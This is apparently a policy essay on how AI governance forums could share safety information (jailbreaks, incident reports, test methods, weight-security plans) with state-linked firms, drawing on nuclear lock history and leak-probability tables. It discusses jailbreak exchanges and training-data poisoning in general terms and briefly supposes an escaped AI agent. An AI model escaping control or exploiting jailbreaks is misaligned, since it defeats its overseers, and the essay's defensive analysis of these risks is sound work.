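In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave its main enemy, the Soviet Union, basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both governments saw the benefit of avoiding an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

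More complex safety technology is harder to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a historical study by Jeffrey Ding, who compared cases in which the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that complex safety systems required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets when it explained how the systems worked.

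RAND also credits earlier contact between experts with making the Soviet exchange possible, and says that a lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. American officials also feared that better control over Pakistan's weapons would encourage the country to keep them closer to launch, which could increase the overall danger. A safer AI model could similarly increase the danger if its safety led an army to use AI in weapons that it would otherwise have kept under human control.

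The Soviet case suggests a test for AI forums. Washington knew the Soviet armed forces were the intended users of the designs, but it could share them because even the armed forces could do little harm with them. Before sending a document to a state-linked firm, a forum could likewise assume that a security service will read it. If that would be acceptable, the firm's ties are not a reason to withhold it.

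The early locks passed the test easily because they were separate from the explosives they guarded. Few AI safety methods will pass as easily. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is part of how the developer builds the model.

### What a security tie adds

A government can order a firm with ties to its security service to hand over what it has learned, so the firm may not be free to keep shared information confidential. A confidentiality agreement gives limited protection against such an order, because the firm may choose to break the contract rather than the law. Secrecy rules may also stop it from telling the other forum members that it has done so. The surest protection is to send the firm less information.

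A security service can also use shared safety information to carry out attacks. It has trained hackers, foreign targets and its government's protection, whereas an ordinary company that learns of a flaw in a competitor's product has little to gain from breaking into the customers' computers, and its staff could go to prison for it.

A security service also has good reason to keep a leak quiet. In 2012 Microsoft could investigate a leak from its warning programme because someone had posted the attack code publicly. If a service had received the code and used it against a few chosen targets, Microsoft might never have known. So if a forum has never found a leak, that is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

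A Chinese developer deciding what to tell an American supplier of the National Security Agency faces the same two problems.

### Six kinds of information, from policies to models

A security service that read a company's safety policy might learn which dangers worry the company, but not how to attack anything. Members that refused to discuss such policies with state-linked firms would lose the chance to agree on common limits and to question a firm whose policy was vague or missing.

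Companies need to be more careful about sharing their plans for protecting a model's weights from theft. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could write common standards for protecting weights, provided each developer keeps its own security measures confidential.

A test method is more sensitive because a firm can use it to improve the ability that it measures. RAND gives the example of a test for cyberattack skills, which a developer could also use to train those skills into a model. But a firm without a good test may release a model without realising how much it would help a criminal. Members could reduce this danger by sharing the software that runs tests while withholding the questions on weapons and hacking. An international network of safety institutes has used two such programs, Inspect from the British safety institute and Project Moonshot from Singapore, in a joint testing trial.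 Firms would still have to write their own dangerous questions, so their results would be harder to compare. Both sides could gain more from joint tests in other languages, since a Chinese firm is well placed to find failures that appear only in Chinese.

Incident reports help other developers recognise the same attack or accident, but a detailed report can also show readers how to carry out the attack. If the attackers worked for a government, they may learn from a report that someone has noticed them and which of their computers to abandon. Members therefore have good reason not to send such a report to a firm tied to that government while they are still investigating. But no government gains from alerting an escaped AI agent, so members can warn one another about an escape at once.

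According to the Frontier Model Forum, the American industry body, companies usually send incident reports only to a regulator or other authority. Other firms may learn nothing from an incident unless somebody passes the lessons on. Members of a governance forum can at least agree on what counts as an incident and what a report should contain without exchanging the reports themselves. China has useful experience with incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three Chinese AI regulations required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing how to design such a system.

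A security service that learned a jailbreak for an American model could use the model to help write malicious code until the developer blocked the jailbreak. The developer of a closed model can block it on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. If members keep a jailbreak secret, other developers may leave the same weakness in their own models.

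A developer should normally be the first to hear about a flaw in its model. Telling Zhipu how to jailbreak GLM-5.2 would help it fix the next version, and would reveal little that Chinese officials could not discover by testing the model themselves. If the jailbreak also worked on Claude, Anthropic could block it before giving Zhipu a general description of the technique.

Most security companies can learn about an unpatched software flaw when the patch is ready or nearly ready, though their customers are less protected until then. The software's maker needs to know earlier so that it can write the patch. If the maker is Chinese, its government may learn of the flaw within two days under the reporting rules. Telling the maker is still usually the better choice, because other people may find the same flaw, and every user would be exposed without a patch.

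Access to a model that is good at hacking lets the firm find new flaws, which was the main objection to giving China access to Claude Mythos. But refusing access leaves the firm's own software less well defended. The developer could offer narrower access by letting the firm check only code that it can prove it owns. Even this would reveal flaws in other people's products, because most companies build their software partly from open-source components that other products also use.

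Outside testers also need some access, because they may find dangers that the developer missed. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing may give a partner privileged access to the model and the test systems, and that a hostile partner could compromise both. A developer could let testers submit questions for a limited time without giving them the weights or an account on its internal network. This would let them find many dangerous behaviours, but not study how the model produces them.

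### How the number of recipients changes the risk

A secret is harder to keep when more firms know it. Suppose each of *n* recipients has the same chance, *p*, of leaking it, and that one firm's conduct does not affect another's. The chance that a given firm keeps the secret is 1 − *p*, and the chance that they all do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

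The figures below are illustrative because nobody knows the real value of *p*. It cannot be determined from Microsoft's experience, since some leaks may never have been discovered.

| Recipients | Chance that each one leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | About 5% |
| 80 | 0.5% | About 33% |
| 10, including one riskier firm | 0.5% for nine, 10% for one | About 14% |
| 80, including one riskier firm | 0.5% for 79, 10% for one | About 39% |

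Sharing a secret with many firms is risky even if each firm is very reliable. For the chance of a leak among 80 recipients to fall to 5%, each would need to have only about a 0.06% chance of leaking the secret. Excluding one risky firm helps most in a small group, where it cuts the chance of a leak by almost two-thirds. It helps much less in the group of 80, where the organiser would do better to send the secret to fewer firms.

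The risk also grows each time members share something new. If ten firms each received a new secret every month and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 45%.

In practice, firms do not leak independently. If ten firms in one country would leak a secret only if their government ordered all of them to hand it over, and the chance of such an order was 0.5%, the chance of a leak would be 0.5% instead of 5%, because either all ten firms would leak or none would. Excluding nine of them would not help, since the government could get the secret from the tenth. However, if the law required firms to report such information routinely, *p* would be close to 100%, and sharing the secret with a single firm would be enough to cause a leak.

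Other connections between firms can make the formula overstate or understate the risk. Hackers who break into a supplier that several members use could steal the same report from all of them, so counting each member separately would exaggerate the risk. A large group may make its members less careful, because a leak is harder to trace to any one member. In that case *p* rises with the number of recipients, and a figure based on a small group would be too low for a large one.

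### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Frontier Model Forum limits its most sensitive exchanges to a few companies. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that it still had six members, all of which had joined its voluntary March 2025 agreement on sharing information (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The exchange covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026:

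- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in AI models, including jailbreaks and the deliberate corruption of training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate models, with details of who may be responsible and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

The organisation says its members have shared all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much members share or whether they hold back their most embarrassing failures.

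The Frontier Model Forum's admission rules do not explicitly exclude state-linked firms. Its *Annual Report* (2025) lists three broad criteria: a member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a documented record on safety and intend to contribute. Zhipu might meet the first but would struggle with the second, because it has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. G42 has published one, but it would have to show that its models or services are advanced enough.

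A Chinese member would also create a more direct conflict, because it could learn which signs the American companies use to detect copying by their Chinese competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the exchange to detect attempts by these competitors to copy their models through distillation, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed its own part. The Americans' concern is partly commercial, but Meserole also told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards.

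A firm from Beijing or Abu Dhabi would have its own reason to hesitate if another member could pass its reports to the US government. Meserole said that many leading developers already had voluntary channels to that government. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might use such a channel to brief an agency on a new capability or on early results from attacking its own model. The February update does not address whether a member could also pass on another firm's reports this way.

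The organisation plans to test sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It could give them only one of the three kinds of information, or only reports about their own models. The law may restrict sharing further. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, which suggests that the rules are uncertain even for American members.

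Bodies that write open standards can admit more firms because they handle fewer secrets. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open protocols for AI agents, announced in February that Huawei had joined as a Gold member. In September, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported plans for another organisation, modelled on the body that oversees American brokers and investment firms. It too could admit more firms than the closed exchange if it only wrote rules, but if it also inspected companies and collected their incident reports, it would need much tighter limits on who could read those reports.

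### Ways to reduce what a recipient can misuse

If safety information is published, a forum doesn't have to judge each recipient, and independent experts can check the information for errors and backdoors. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop's proceedings, reported that AI companies were often willing to publish research on testing models and tracing AI-generated content. It argued that they could do so while restricting research that improves performance, because the two kinds of research were separate. The examples of cyberattack tests and interpretability suggest that they are not entirely separate. Publication also gives the information to criminals, so it suits material that helps defenders more than attackers, such as a test for bias or an account of a flaw that most users have already fixed.

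Members can also share results without the methods behind them. A developer could report that its model had failed a test of weapons knowledge without revealing the questions, but the others would have to take its word. A sealed test could give them better evidence:

1. The developer supplies the model and an outside tester supplies the questions, without either seeing the other's material.
2. A protected computer system runs the test and releases only the score.
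3. A technical check confirms that the system used the agreed model and questions.

Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials suggesting that such systems can keep test data private. Rivals would still have to agree on who builds the system, because the builder could hide a backdoor in it. They would also see only the score, which might show that a model was dangerous but not how to make it safer.

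Delayed release works well for the details of software flaws, which a forum could send to a state-linked firm after most users have installed the patch. Delay offers little protection when the information stays dangerous, as with tests of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons, and it can defeat the purpose of a warning about an ongoing attack. During an attack, the forum could immediately send the firm the addresses to block, then explain how the attack worked after victims have repaired their systems.

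A neutral intermediary could collect reports from rival firms, remove details that identify the victims and pass on what others need to protect themselves. Chinese companies are unlikely to see a body of six American developers as neutral, so an institute in a country such as Singapore might be more acceptable to both sides. It would still have to obey local law, and its collection of secrets would make it a target for intelligence services. The institute could limit the damage from a break-in by deleting each original report once it had passed on the useful parts, and by refusing to hold details of unpatched flaws.
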